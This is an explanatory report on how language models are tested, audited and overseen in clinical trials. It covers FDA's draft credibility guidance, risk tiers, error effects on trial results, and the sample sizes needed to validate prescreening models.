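# Testing, audits, security controls and human oversight for language models in clinical trials

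## What do language models do in clinical trials, and what happens when they are wrong?

A clinical trial tests a treatment in people according to a protocol, a written plan that sets out who may take part, what they receive and how the researchers will measure the result. Trials also involve many other documents, including consent forms, clinic notes, safety reports and a long final report. Drug companies, research companies and hospitals have started using large language models (LLMs) to read and write some of these documents. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in response to the text it is given. Its output is usually fluent whether or not it is correct, so someone has to find the errors, preferably before they affect patients or the trial's results.

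Four safeguards are meant to do that. Testing before deployment compares the model's answers with answers experts have agreed on. In an independent audit, someone outside the project checks whether the model and the people running it did what they were supposed to. Security controls limit who can reach the trial's data or tamper with the model's instructions. Human oversight gives a person the job, and ideally the time, to check the output and overrule it. It is fairly easy to collect evidence that a safeguard finds errors, but much harder to get evidence that a trial using it ends with fewer errors or less harm.

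### Who does what in a trial

Good clinical practice (GCP) is the international standard for protecting trial participants and producing reliable results. ICH, the council through which drug regulators and industry agree on common rules, publishes the standard, which sets out each party's role (ICH, 2026). The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for starting and running the trial, and it often pays a contract research organisation to do parts of the work. Participants enrol and come for visits at trial sites, which are hospitals or clinics, and an investigator at each site is responsible for how the trial treats them. An ethics committee reviews the protocol and the consent form before anyone enrols, and members with ties to the sponsor or the investigator do not vote. Regulators review protocols and results and can inspect the sites.

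A sponsor that pays a contractor to extract data remains responsible for those data. ICH extends the sponsor's oversight to anything the contractor subcontracts, so the sponsor is also responsible for a language model that a subcontractor uses.

### Drafting the protocol, and how a model writes

A clinical trial starts with a protocol, which typically runs to 50–150 pages or more and can take three to six months to prepare. This makes it an obvious candidate for automation.

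A language model splits text into short pieces (tokens). Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most software picks with some randomness, weighted by those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. This procedure doesn't look up facts, and a false sentence can be very probable.

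In *From RAGs to riches*, Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write the eligibility and endpoint sections of trial protocols for 14 diseases, with five repeats of each request because the answers vary. The medical terminology was right more than 99% of the time. On "clinical thinking and logic", which measured how closely the text followed regulatory guidance, the model scored just over 40%. Its draft for a tuberculosis trial would have looked professional to anyone who did not know the guidance, but it excluded patients with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. Under the guidance, sponsors should include people with HIV, because so many tuberculosis patients have it, and the other groups where feasible.

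They then added retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The sources were regulatory guidance, a database of registered trials and the scientific literature. The model stays the same, but its input now includes the right guidance if the search found it. The score for eligibility sections rose from about 33% to 86%, and for endpoint sections from about 50% to 73%. The references in the new drafts were correct and appropriate nearly 80% of the time.

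These scores should be treated with caution because GPT-4 helped grade its own output, and the study didn't compare that output with protocols written by people. Markey and colleagues all work for a consultancy, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. They report that first drafts took minutes instead of days or weeks, while the whole process from draft to final document became 25–50% shorter or more. The overall saving is smaller because experts still have to review everything.

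### From the consent form to the final report

A model can also rewrite the consent form in plainer language before the ethics committee sees it. Once the trial is approved, sites start prescreening, which means searching patient records for people who may qualify before approaching them. A model can compare the free text of clinic notes with the eligibility criteria and list candidates for staff to check.

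During the trial, staff copy facts from source records (original documents such as clinic notes and laboratory reports) into the trial database. A model can extract those facts. It can also find adverse events in the notes and code them, which means matching the doctor's wording to a standard term. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 articles on this kind of work. One GPT-4o system for finding the side effects of immunotherapy detected 74–88% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 85–94% of non-cases (its specificity).

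Despite those figures, the system flagged too many events. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the side effect, a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 finds 40 of them, but it also flags 95 of the 950 patients without it. About 70% of its alerts are false, and it misses ten real cases. In another study in the review, GPT-4 was right on about 64% of notes when it looked for the side effects of a cell therapy for cancer. Zitu and colleagues knew of no immunotherapy tool whose performance had been demonstrated in a prospective trial.

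Some events also need endpoint adjudication, in which experts apply fixed rules to decide whether they count as trial outcomes. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* describes a specialised model that sorted 1,046 interview summaries from a randomised trial into deaths, hospital stays and medication use. The model outperformed general-purpose models and human adjudicators. However, this was a secondary analysis, and it does not show how the model would perform if a trial's result depended on its classifications. At the end of a trial, a model can also draft the final report.

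### Which of these uses are established

Drafting and prescreening are the uses furthest along. At a January 2026 meeting recorded in Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026), regulators, sponsors, researchers and technology developers considered both ready for use now, though "not at scale". They also listed "adjudication of selected endpoints" as a ready, low-risk use, but the same document classifies anything that directly affects endpoint determination as high-risk. These classifications seem to conflict, unless "selected" means only the easy cases.

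Surveys give a rough idea of how common all this is. They count AI of every kind, and they come from companies that sell services to trials. For WCG CenterWatch's *2025 CenterWatch AI Benchmarking Report* (2025), 444 people answered questions in September and October 2025:

| | Pilots or small-scale use | Regular use in several areas | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 32% | 18% | 3% |
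| Service providers | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| Trial sites | 30% | 7% | 2% |

Among organisations that had started using AI, the most common use was recruitment at sites (66%) and protocol design at sponsors (51%). Medidata's *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a third of organisations used AI in at least a handful of their trials and the rest were exploring or piloting it. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their results don't show a trend. The use of language models to detect and adjudicate adverse events seems limited to research and pilots so far.

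### Elsa, the regulator's own assistant

Regulators use these models too. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff an assistant, Elsa, partly to speed up its reviews of trial protocols. On 23 July Sarah Owermohle of CNN reported that Elsa was making up studies, a story that Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) and other outlets picked up. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, CNN spoke to six current and former employees. Three found Elsa helpful for things like meeting notes, and three said that it cited studies that do not exist. Fluent output that a model's sources do not support is usually called hallucination. "It hallucinates confidently," one employee said. Another, quoted by The New Republic, complained of losing time to constant checking.

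The FDA's spokesman replied that CNN had taken its information out of context and had relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. Gizmodo asked him what was inaccurate and got no answer. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that the agency's head of AI conceded that Elsa can hallucinate.

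A few anonymous accounts are not enough to establish how often this happened, and none of the coverage identifies a drug decision that it affected. FDA has since connected Elsa to its own data. It says human experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output, but gives no figures on how many errors they catch.

### Who gets hurt, and who would notice

ICH asks sponsors to judge a risk by how likely the harm is, how detectable it is, and what it would do to participants or results. Detectability varies a great deal from task to task:

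| Task | Typical error | Who is harmed | Would a later step catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the protocol | An exclusion that contradicts guidance; an invented reference | Patients whom the trial shuts out | Often: sponsor, ethics committee and regulator all read it |
| Simplifying the consent form | A risk left out or softened | Participants who agree without knowing it | Perhaps, if the ethics committee compares the form with the protocol |
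| Prescreening | An ineligible patient on the list | That patient, if enrolled | Usually: staff check eligibility before enrolment |
| Prescreening | An eligible patient left off the list | That patient, and a trial that recruits too few people | Rarely |
| Extracting data | A wrong date, dose or unit | Future patients, through a wrong result | Sometimes, if someone compares it with the source record |
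| Coding adverse events | A missed event or the wrong term | Current participants | False alarms usually; missed events rarely |
| Supporting adjudication | An event wrongly counted or dismissed | Future patients, through a wrong result | Only if experts review the same case |
| Writing the final report | A claim that the data do not support | Regulators, doctors and their patients | Often, if a reviewer checks it against the data |

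The two prescreening rows cover two errors that the same model can make in the same job. If it wrongly puts a patient on the list, a nurse opens the record, a doctor examines the patient, and more visits follow. Several people have a chance to notice the problem, though the patient may still come to harm if they all miss it. If the model wrongly leaves a patient off, nobody calls the patient, and monitors and auditors, who work from trial records, will usually find no record of the patient. A site that checks only the patients on the list could conclude that its model is excellent even if the model misses half of the people who qualify.

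The effect of errors in the data depends mostly on whether they fall equally on the groups that the trial compares (its arms). Suppose that 20% of patients in the control arm and 15% in the treated arm have a heart attack. A model that, in both arms, catches 90% of these events and wrongly counts 5% of the patients who had none will report rates of 22% and 17.75%. This shrinks the difference from 5 percentage points to 4.25. In general, when error rates are equal in both arms, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. The treatment therefore looks weaker than it is, and the trial needs more patients to detect its effect.

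Now suppose that the treatment does nothing, so 20% of patients in each arm have a heart attack, but the model detects 90% of the events in the control arm and only 70% in the treated arm. It will report rates of 22% in the control arm and 18% in the treated arm, a benefit that does not exist. Enrolling more patients will make this false result look more certain.

In an open-label trial, where staff and patients know which treatment each patient is getting, a model's error rate may differ between arms. If staff write fuller notes about one arm, the model has more information about those patients. For much the same reason, ICH says that adjudication committees should typically not know which treatment a patient received. A model that reads raw clinic notes is not blinded in this way unless someone first removes clues to the treatment. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, a review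 of stroke trials, suggests that adjudication may be more worthwhile where blinding is inadequate.

Errors that are equally common in each arm of a trial can be fairly harmless if there are few of them. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* describes a stroke trial in which a single assessor scored 7.2% of patients higher than the expert committee did and 3.4% lower. The errors did not differ between the arms, and the estimated treatment effect did not change. In simulations of brain injury trials, however, error rates of 10–20% reduced precision.

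This is also why finding errors does not always improve a trial. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* compared the results of ADVANCE, a large trial of blood pressure and glucose control, before and after an expert committee reviewed the investigators' diagnoses. For the blood pressure treatment, four of the nine estimates moved slightly in its favour, three moved slightly against it and two did not change. The review reassured funders and regulators, and it might have mattered more in a trial of another design, but ADVANCE's results would have been about the same without it.

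## How much checking does each use need, and who requires it?

Expert review hardly changed ADVANCE's results, but in another trial a wrong answer about one patient could be fatal. Regulators and researchers mostly agree that the amount of checking should depend on what could go wrong. They agree less about how to rate the risk of particular uses, and much of what they have written is advice rather than requirements.

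FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sets out one such approach. It covers any AI whose output a sponsor uses to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA asks the sponsor to establish the model's credibility, meaning evidence-based trust in its performance. Credibility applies only to one context of use, which is the specific role the model plays in answering a specific question. A model that is credible for coding adverse events may not be credible for deciding whether a patient had a stroke.

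### FDA's seven steps

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other evidence they will use with it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this context of use.

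The amount of checking depends on model risk, which is assessed in step 3 and combines two ratings that the sponsor makes separately. Model influence is how much the model's output counts in the decision, compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong, and FDA recommends considering how likely that outcome is as well as how severe. The consequence rating doesn't depend on the model, because sending the wrong patient home is equally dangerous whether a nurse or a computer made the mistake.

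FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical drug, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after the dose, but the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that low-risk participants can go home. In the proposed context of use, the model's output alone determines who goes home, so its influence is high. Model risk is also high, because it combines this influence with a high consequence of error: a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly.

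A second example, from manufacturing, shows how a sponsor can lower the rating. A camera system checks how full each vial of Drug B is. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also independently measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk drops to medium.

Drug A's sponsor could do something similar. If a doctor assessed each participant from other evidence before sending anyone home, the model would have less influence, although a mistake would be just as dangerous. This only works if the doctor makes a separate assessment, because simply signing off on the model's rating would not reduce its influence. Where a person works with the model, FDA recommends testing the two together and not just the model.

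FDA's examples stop at step 3 because the right tests depend on the details of each drug programme. For step 4, FDA says a plan can describe the model, the data used to develop it, how its developers trained it, and how the sponsor will evaluate it. The test data should be independent of the development data, for instance by coming from a different trial or health system, and every performance figure should have a confidence interval. FDA may ask for very little of this for some low-risk models, and for all of it and more for high-risk models. It also expects stricter pass marks for high-risk models but doesn't set them. The sponsor proposes them, ideally in an early meeting with the agency.

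Some items on this list are hard to provide for large language models. A sponsor that uses a pre-trained model should name the pre-training dataset. Sponsors that rent a commercial model usually can't, because developers disclose little about their training data. Sponsors also struggle to prove that test data are independent of training data that only the developer has seen. FDA asks for these details "as applicable", which leaves open how much a sponsor may omit.

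FDA's medical device centre has started to address this problem for its own products. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, reports that the centre published a discussion paper in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI. In it, the centre acknowledges that device makers have limited insight into models built by other companies. One idea is to evaluate such devices somewhat like clinicians, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by confirmation in realistic conditions. Another is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. None of this applies to a model that screens records or drafts documents for a trial, unless the model itself counts as a device.

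If the evidence at step 7 falls short, the sponsor can add other evidence so that it relies less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, put controls in place, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it has to revise or drop the context of use.

### What the draft leaves out

FDA excludes drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only make operations more efficient, such as "internal workflows, resource allocation, drafting/writing a regulatory submission", but only if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

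That condition can be hard to apply. A model that turns a recording of a meeting into minutes is clearly outside the guidance. It is less clear whether the guidance covers drafting the final report or prescreening patients, which also look like operational tasks. An invented side-effect rate in the report could mislead a regulator if no reviewer noticed it. If a prescreening model tends to miss patients with long, complicated records, the trial may enrol people who are healthier than those who will eventually take the drug. FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask.

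The draft also does not cover cybersecurity, the protection of human participants, or when a model counts as a medical device. FDA notes that sponsors should still consider cybersecurity and participant protection.

FDA's two ratings also leave out how easily people can detect a harm, although a footnote mentions that some risk tools consider it. ICH asks sponsors to consider detectability. If a prescreening model misses eligible patients, the error could get a mild rating under FDA's scheme and go uncorrected for the whole trial because nobody sees it.

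### Three tiers, and the case against checking everything equally

At the January 2026 meeting that Duke Clinical Research Institute convened, participants sorted uses into three tiers:

- **Low risk:** drafting, summarising and routing work. Light checks are enough.
- **Intermediate risk:** uses that inform trial operations or analyses. These need validation focused on the elements most critical to the trial's quality.
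- **High risk:** uses that directly affect endpoint determination, conclusions about cause and effect, or decisions that face patients. These need rigorous analytic and clinical validation.

Report drafting belongs in the low tier and endpoint adjudication in the high tier. Prescreening could fit either the low or the intermediate tier. The participants called it a low-risk operational tool, but it also informs trial operations, which is how they described the intermediate tier.

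FDA has not rated these uses. The ratings in the last two columns below are this report's answers to FDA's two questions, and another reader might reasonably choose different ones.

| Use | Duke tier | Model's influence | Consequence of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the final report, with expert review | Low | Low | High if a false claim reaches the regulator |
| Prescreening: patients the model lists | Low, arguably intermediate | Low, since staff check each patient | High if an ineligible patient enrols |
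| Prescreening: patients the model leaves out | Low, arguably intermediate | High, since usually nobody checks | Low for most patients; higher if it skews who enrols |
| Adjudication, with experts judging each case separately | High | Low to medium | High |
| Adjudication by the model alone | High | High | High |

Duke assigns tiers mostly by task, while FDA's ratings also depend on who else reviews the case. Duke's tiers are quicker to use, but they can hide a problem because prescreening gets a single tier even though its two kinds of error are very different.

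The participants mainly complained that organisations don't make these distinctions. When a hospital or sponsor puts a drafting tool through the same validation as a tool that determines endpoints, the drafting tool gets stuck at the pilot stage. The participants called this overvalidation and blamed it for delays, particularly to low-risk tools. They also thought that slow governance, badly aligned incentives and anxiety about inspections now hold AI back more than its performance does.

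Tala Fakhouri has made a similar complaint. She worked on the guidance at FDA and is now chief AI and regulatory strategy officer at Parexel, a contract research organisation. She told the reporter Brittany Trang that FDA meant the guidance to be flexible, but that companies were reading it as conservatively as possible to avoid risk.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from people's experience. The Duke brief has no figures for how long validation delays a tool or how many errors the extra checks find. Many of the people making the argument also stand to gain from lighter checks. Sponsors, research companies and technology developers took part in the Duke meeting, and Parexel sells trial services. A company that reads the guidance cautiously may be acting sensibly, since FDA has set no pass marks and an inspector could arrive years later.

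### The stricter case: some uses are off limits

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed barring large language models from all critical tasks in drug manufacturing, whereas proportionate checking assumes that enough testing can make a model acceptable for almost any use. The proposal, a draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines, was open for comment until October. It permits AI in critical tasks only if the model no longer changes once in use and always gives the same output for the same input. Large language models may do non-critical work, meaning work with no direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

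Annex 22 is a draft with no legal force, and it would not govern clinical trials even if the Commission adopted it unchanged. If the same rule applied to trials, it would bar language models from endpoint adjudication and data extraction, however well they scored, but would still allow them to be used for drafting under supervision.

The argument for such a rule is that these models' output is partly random, so a correct answer in a test does not guarantee the same answer to the same question next week. A model can also fail on an input that nobody tested. In a factory, one undetected fault can affect a whole batch, and older, more predictable software can often do the job instead.

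The argument for an outright ban is weaker for trials. The alternative to a model that reads clinic notes is usually a person, and people's judgments vary too. In one stroke trial, a single assessor disagreed with the expert committee on about one patient in ten. The sponsor can also freeze the model's version, reduce the randomness and repeat each case several times to measure how much the answers vary. A ban would exclude even a model that made fewer errors than the people it replaced. The disagreement is about how far to trust a test on a sample of cases to predict the next case, and a factory and a hospital might need different answers.

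### What binds and what only advises

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, has also published advice in a guideline on computerised systems in trials (2023) and a reflection paper on AI (2024). EMA and FDA jointly developed ten principles of good AI practice, published in January 2026. Older laws also apply to trials, whatever technology the sponsor uses.

| Rule or paper | Status | What it means for a language model in a trial |
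|---|---|---|
| US rules on consent, ethics committees and investigational drugs | Law | They apply with or without AI |
| US rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) | Law | Validate systems that handle required records; keep time-stamped audit trails |
| GCP guideline, ICH E6(R3) | Recommended by FDA; EU law requires GCP principles | Match the validation of a system to its use and its possible effects |
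| EU AI Act | Law, with a research exemption | Depends on the model and its purpose |
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Advice | The seven steps |
| FDA and EMA principles, January 2026 | Advice | Developers "can consider" them |
| EMA guideline and reflection paper | Advice | More scrutiny where the risk to patients or results is higher |
| Draft Annex 22 | Draft, manufacturing only | None |

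In the draft guidance, FDA explains that "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement, and that sponsors can use another approach if it satisfies the law. At the end of June 2026, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the drug centre's page on the subject, still listed the January 2025 draft, and no final version seems to have followed. Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its pages use both terms during the transition, so anyone searching for a final version may need to try both.

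Advice can still matter. Inspectors drew up EMA's guideline on computerised systems, so a sponsor that ignores it should expect questions. The tools it covers explicitly include AI for recruitment, eligibility, coding and event adjudication. The older laws also apply to language models, although they don't mention them. If a model fills in the trial database, the sponsor has to show that the system works as intended and that someone can trace each entry and change.

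The research exemption in the EU AI Act covers only AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". A model built and used only to adjudicate trial outcomes probably qualifies, but a general commercial model that a hospital also uses for discharge letters fits the wording much less well. A use outside the exemption is not automatically high-risk, and most trial paperwork is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even when the exemption applies, sponsors must still meet their duties under trial law and data protection law.

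### A proposed pilot, and new people at FDA

FDA has proposed a pilot to learn more about AI in early-phase trials, the small first studies that look mainly at safety and dose, by working with sponsors that are running or planning them. *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), which FDA published in April, invited comments on the pilot. FDA hopes that AI can help with recruitment, dose selection, safety monitoring and the decision whether to proceed to a larger trial. The pilot would apply FDA's nonbinding draft guidance to actual trials, along with principles from a risk management framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

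FDA asked the public some questions that existing research on these tools mostly doesn't answer. It asked how to assess AI's effect on adverse event rates and protocol deviations, and whether to compare AI-supported trials with past trials, concurrent trials without AI, or simulations. A pilot that measured these effects could show whether trials using AI result in less harm, which scores on test cases can't show. But a small pilot would be unlikely to detect a change in rare harms, and sponsors that volunteer are probably more careful than average.

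Respondents supported the pilot but wanted more detail. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, a report by the regulatory affairs society RAPS, describes requests from industry and academic groups for clearer objectives, a governance structure with specific metrics, and alignment with other regulators. The Duke-Margolis health policy institute wanted FDA to share lessons with the whole industry during the pilot.

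When the FDA announced the request, it planned to publish selection criteria in July and choose participants in August (FDA, 2026). It then extended the comment period in a notice published on 28 May, the day before the original deadline (FDA, 2026). It is unclear whether the agency has chosen any participants. A separate programme, the Expedited IND Pilot, opened for applications in September. It pairs drug companies with research institutions to speed up the first trial of a drug in humans, and does not test AI (FDA, 2026).

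The people behind FDA's AI policy have also changed. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that Commissioner Marty Makary has stepped down and the agency has lost its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, and its acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas says AI remains a top priority, but Fakhouri told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work.

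The turnover at FDA could help or hurt guidance. According to PharmaVoice, where Bilodeau's article first appeared, FDA under Makary sometimes announced policy changes in journal articles or press conferences instead of through its usual guidance process. It now seems to be returning to that process. *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden, likewise describes Diamantas as reorienting the agency around its career scientists. Sponsors may find a more orderly process easier to plan for, but it won't necessarily produce final guidance any sooner.

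### Who pays for the checking

Responsibility and cost don't always fall on the same organisation. Under GCP the sponsor is responsible for the trial's data, so it has good reason to pay for testing a model that extracts them. A hospital that uses its own model for prescreening may have to pay for the tests itself, even though the sponsor benefits from faster recruitment. Duke Clinical Research Institute's list of remaining tasks includes clarifying who pays for AI infrastructure and how they recover the money.

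A rough calculation shows why this matters to small sites. Suppose that a hospital wants to know its prescreening model's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. If the true figure is about 90%, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 eligible patients.

If one patient in 20 is eligible, staff have to read about 2,800 records to find 140 eligible patients. At ten minutes a record, that takes more than 460 hours, not counting the time for a second person to check the answers. The number of records hardly depends on the size of the hospital. A large centre can spread the work over dozens of trials, but a clinic that hopes to enrol six patients in one trial would do better to search its records by hand. Reading only a sample of the records that the model rejected would reduce the work, but it gives less precise results when eligible patients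 are rare.

Small companies have a similar problem. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq (2026), warn that FDA's pilot could lead to more documentation, monitoring and vendor oversight, a particular burden for small biotech companies. They also see a risk of expensive "box-checking" that does little to reduce risk. Crowell sells advice on these requirements, so it has an interest in making them sound demanding, but the warning is reasonable because documenting a review of the model costs money whether or not the review finds anything.

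Poorer countries get little attention in this discussion. In its request for comments, FDA asked how to include organisations of different sizes, but not how sites in low-income countries would manage. The Duke brief does not mention these sites either. Test results from one country may also be a poor guide to performance in another, where notes may be in a different language, use local abbreviations or exist only on paper. FDA warns that performance can change from one setting to the next. A multinational sponsor can pay for local tests, but a university or health ministry that runs its own trial may be unable to, and would then have to use an untested model or none.

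Sharing methods and materials across organizations would lower the cost of checking. The Duke participants recommended that health systems, regulators, sponsors and developers document governance arrangements that have worked, so that others can reuse them. Shared test sets would also help, although privacy rules limit the sharing of patient records, and each site would still need some cases of its own.

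Sites can also choose uses that need less checking. A clinic that lacks the resources to measure how many patients its model misses can keep its existing search and use the model only to suggest additional names. Staff then check each new name as they would any other, and a patient the model misses is no worse off than before.

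## How is a language model tested before a trial uses it?

Suppose a hospital wants a model to prescreen patients for a heart failure trial. Nobody will read the charts of the patients it leaves out, so the hospital needs to know beforehand how many eligible patients it misses. In the basic test, people who know the protocol read a set of charts and agree on the right answers, the model reads the same charts, and someone counts the differences. The hard parts are choosing the charts, establishing the right answers and deciding what score is good enough.

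### Fixing the task and the tolerable error

The task "find eligible patients" is too vague to test. The team has to decide which documents the model reads and up to what date, whether it gives one answer per patient or one per criterion, and whether it may answer that the chart lacks the information.

Then the team decides how much error it can tolerate, with separate limits for missed patients and false alarms, because a useless model can still have high overall accuracy. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a condition documented in 5% of notes, where a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time and misses every case. The primer also recommends writing the endpoints and any pass mark into a protocol or analysis plan in advance. A team that sees a score of 91% before setting a pass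 mark will find it easy to believe that 90% was always its target.

FDA sets no pass mark, but a hospital can base one on how well the process that the model would replace performs. If staff who search by hand miss 15% of eligible patients, a model that misses 5% is an improvement. The hospital can only know this if it scores the staff and the model on the same charts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes such a comparison at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. An expert panel made diagnoses from 300 patient records, and the researchers compared the panel's diagnoses with those made by the models and the ward.

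### Building the reference set

The charts and their agreed answers make up the reference set, and the charts should come from the sites that will use the model. A good score on medical exam questions is a poor substitute because an exam question is a tidy paragraph containing everything relevant, while a real chart may hold years of copied text and two medication lists that disagree. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) argues that researchers should check such benchmarks against real patient records before treating a high score as evidence of clinical ability. Published cases also have the problem that the model may have seen them in training.

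McKinney and colleagues suggest testing on consecutive cases, which include the unclear ones that a person picking good examples would skip. They also warn against giving the model information from later in the patient's care. For example, a test of whether a model can recognise sepsis is too easy if the chart already shows the antibiotics. A prescreening test would have the same problem if the chart included a later note that the patient had joined the trial, so each test chart should stop at the date on which screening would have happened.

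Ideally, two people read each chart without seeing the model's answer or each other's, and then resolve their disagreements. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) used a similar method to test a model that fills in a clinical registry, a database of standard facts about patients. The two experienced readers agreed on about 98% of questions before reconciling the rest. Criteria that call for judgement, such as a life expectancy of more than a year, will probably produce more disagreement.

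The team also needs to score the model on different charts from those it used to write the model's instructions (the prompt). People usually write prompts by trial and error. If the model misses a patient because the doctor wrote "HFrEF", an abbreviation for one type of heart failure, someone adds the abbreviation to the prompt. The model then gets that chart right, but the chart no longer shows how it will handle an abbreviation nobody anticipated. The registry study had 501 reference answers for its pilot and another 4,214 for validation. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which describes a dataset that models extracted from hospital discharge summaries, reports a final check that began only after the developers froze the whole process. Three doctors compared the extractions with the source text, and the team left the errors they found uncorrected, so the published accuracy describes the data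 users get.

The team should split the notes by patient, because one patient's notes often repeat each other word for word. In a trial with several sites, the team can keep all the charts from one site for scoring, which also tests whether the prompt works on notes by doctors whose notes were not used to develop it.

### How many charts are enough?

Suppose the hospital decides that the model may miss at most 5% of eligible patients, and in the test it misses none. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of it missing none of n eligible patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

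(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Drug safety researchers use the same "rule of three" when no participant in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that observing no events does not prove there is no risk. A bound of 5% requires about 60 eligible patients, and if one patient in ten is eligible, staff have to read about 600 charts to find them.

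That is the smallest test that can work, and a good model will often fail it. A model that really misses 2% of eligible patients has only a 30% chance of getting through 60 of them without a miss. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim:

| Eligible patients in the test | Misses allowed | Charts to read, if 1 in 10 is eligible | Chance that a model with a 2% miss rate passes |
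|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 600 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 930 | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 1,810 | 70% |

The hospital has to pick a row before the test. If it starts with 60 patients, sees one miss and then adds 33 more patients, it has given the model a second chance to pass, and the 5% limit no longer holds as stated.

The test measures false alarms much more precisely because 540 of the 600 patients are ineligible. If the model correctly rules out about 90% of them, the margin of error is roughly 2.5 percentage points.

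Measuring the miss rate in a subgroup takes a larger test, because the rule of three applies to subgroups too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes this point about side effects. If 15% of eligible patients are over 80, a test with 60 eligible patients includes about nine of them. Even if the model finds all nine, its miss rate in that age group could be as high as 28%. To include 60 eligible patients over 80, the test would need about 400 eligible patients in all, or 4,000 charts.

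Rare criteria are even harder to test. If the protocol excludes people with an organ transplant, and one chart in 200 mentions one, staff would have to read about 12,000 charts to find 60. A hospital would more likely search its billing codes or pharmacy records for transplant patients, but this tends to find the easy cases. The search will miss patients whose transplant appears only in an old letter, and those are the patients the hospital wanted a language model to find. A test set built this way also has a much higher proportion of transplant patients than the clinic does, so a larger share of the model's alerts will be correct in testing than in use.

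MIMIC-Note-Extract used a different formula to choose its sample size. With an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of error of 6 percentage points, the formula gave a minimum of 171 cases for each section of the summary. This is a reasonable way to estimate average accuracy, but it provides little information about a seriously harmful error that occurs in one case in a hundred.

### Running the test and reading the errors

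Because the model's answers vary from run to run, McKinney and colleagues recommend running each case several times with a locked model version and fixed settings. They also suggest submitting each case separately, so that earlier charts cannot influence the answer.

Some teams then take a majority vote, which helps only when the errors are random. If the model gets a chart right on 80% of runs, the majority of five runs will be right about 94% of the time. But if it gets a chart right on only 20% of runs, perhaps because it misunderstands the criterion, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time. Extra runs also can't replace extra patients, since five runs on 60 charts still test the model on only 60 people.

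The average score can be misleading. In the registry study, 87% of the model's answers exactly matched the reference answers. Across the 157 questions with at least 20 scored answers, accuracy ranged from 12% to 100%. It was 100% on 61 questions and below 80% on 18. The model did best on whether an event had happened or a patient had taken a drug (96.1%) and worst on when events had happened (62.0%). Errors about timing could matter a great deal in a trial, because eligibility often depends on when something happened, such as whether a patient had a heart attack within the past six months. A model with a good average could still get such a criterion wrong for many patients.

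The team should score each criterion separately and then read the errors. If the software never gave the model the relevant letter, the document search needs fixing. If two doctors also disagree about the chart, the criterion may be ambiguous, and a better prompt won't help until someone clarifies the protocol. After changing the system to address these errors, the team needs to score the new version on new charts.

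### When the reference answers are wrong

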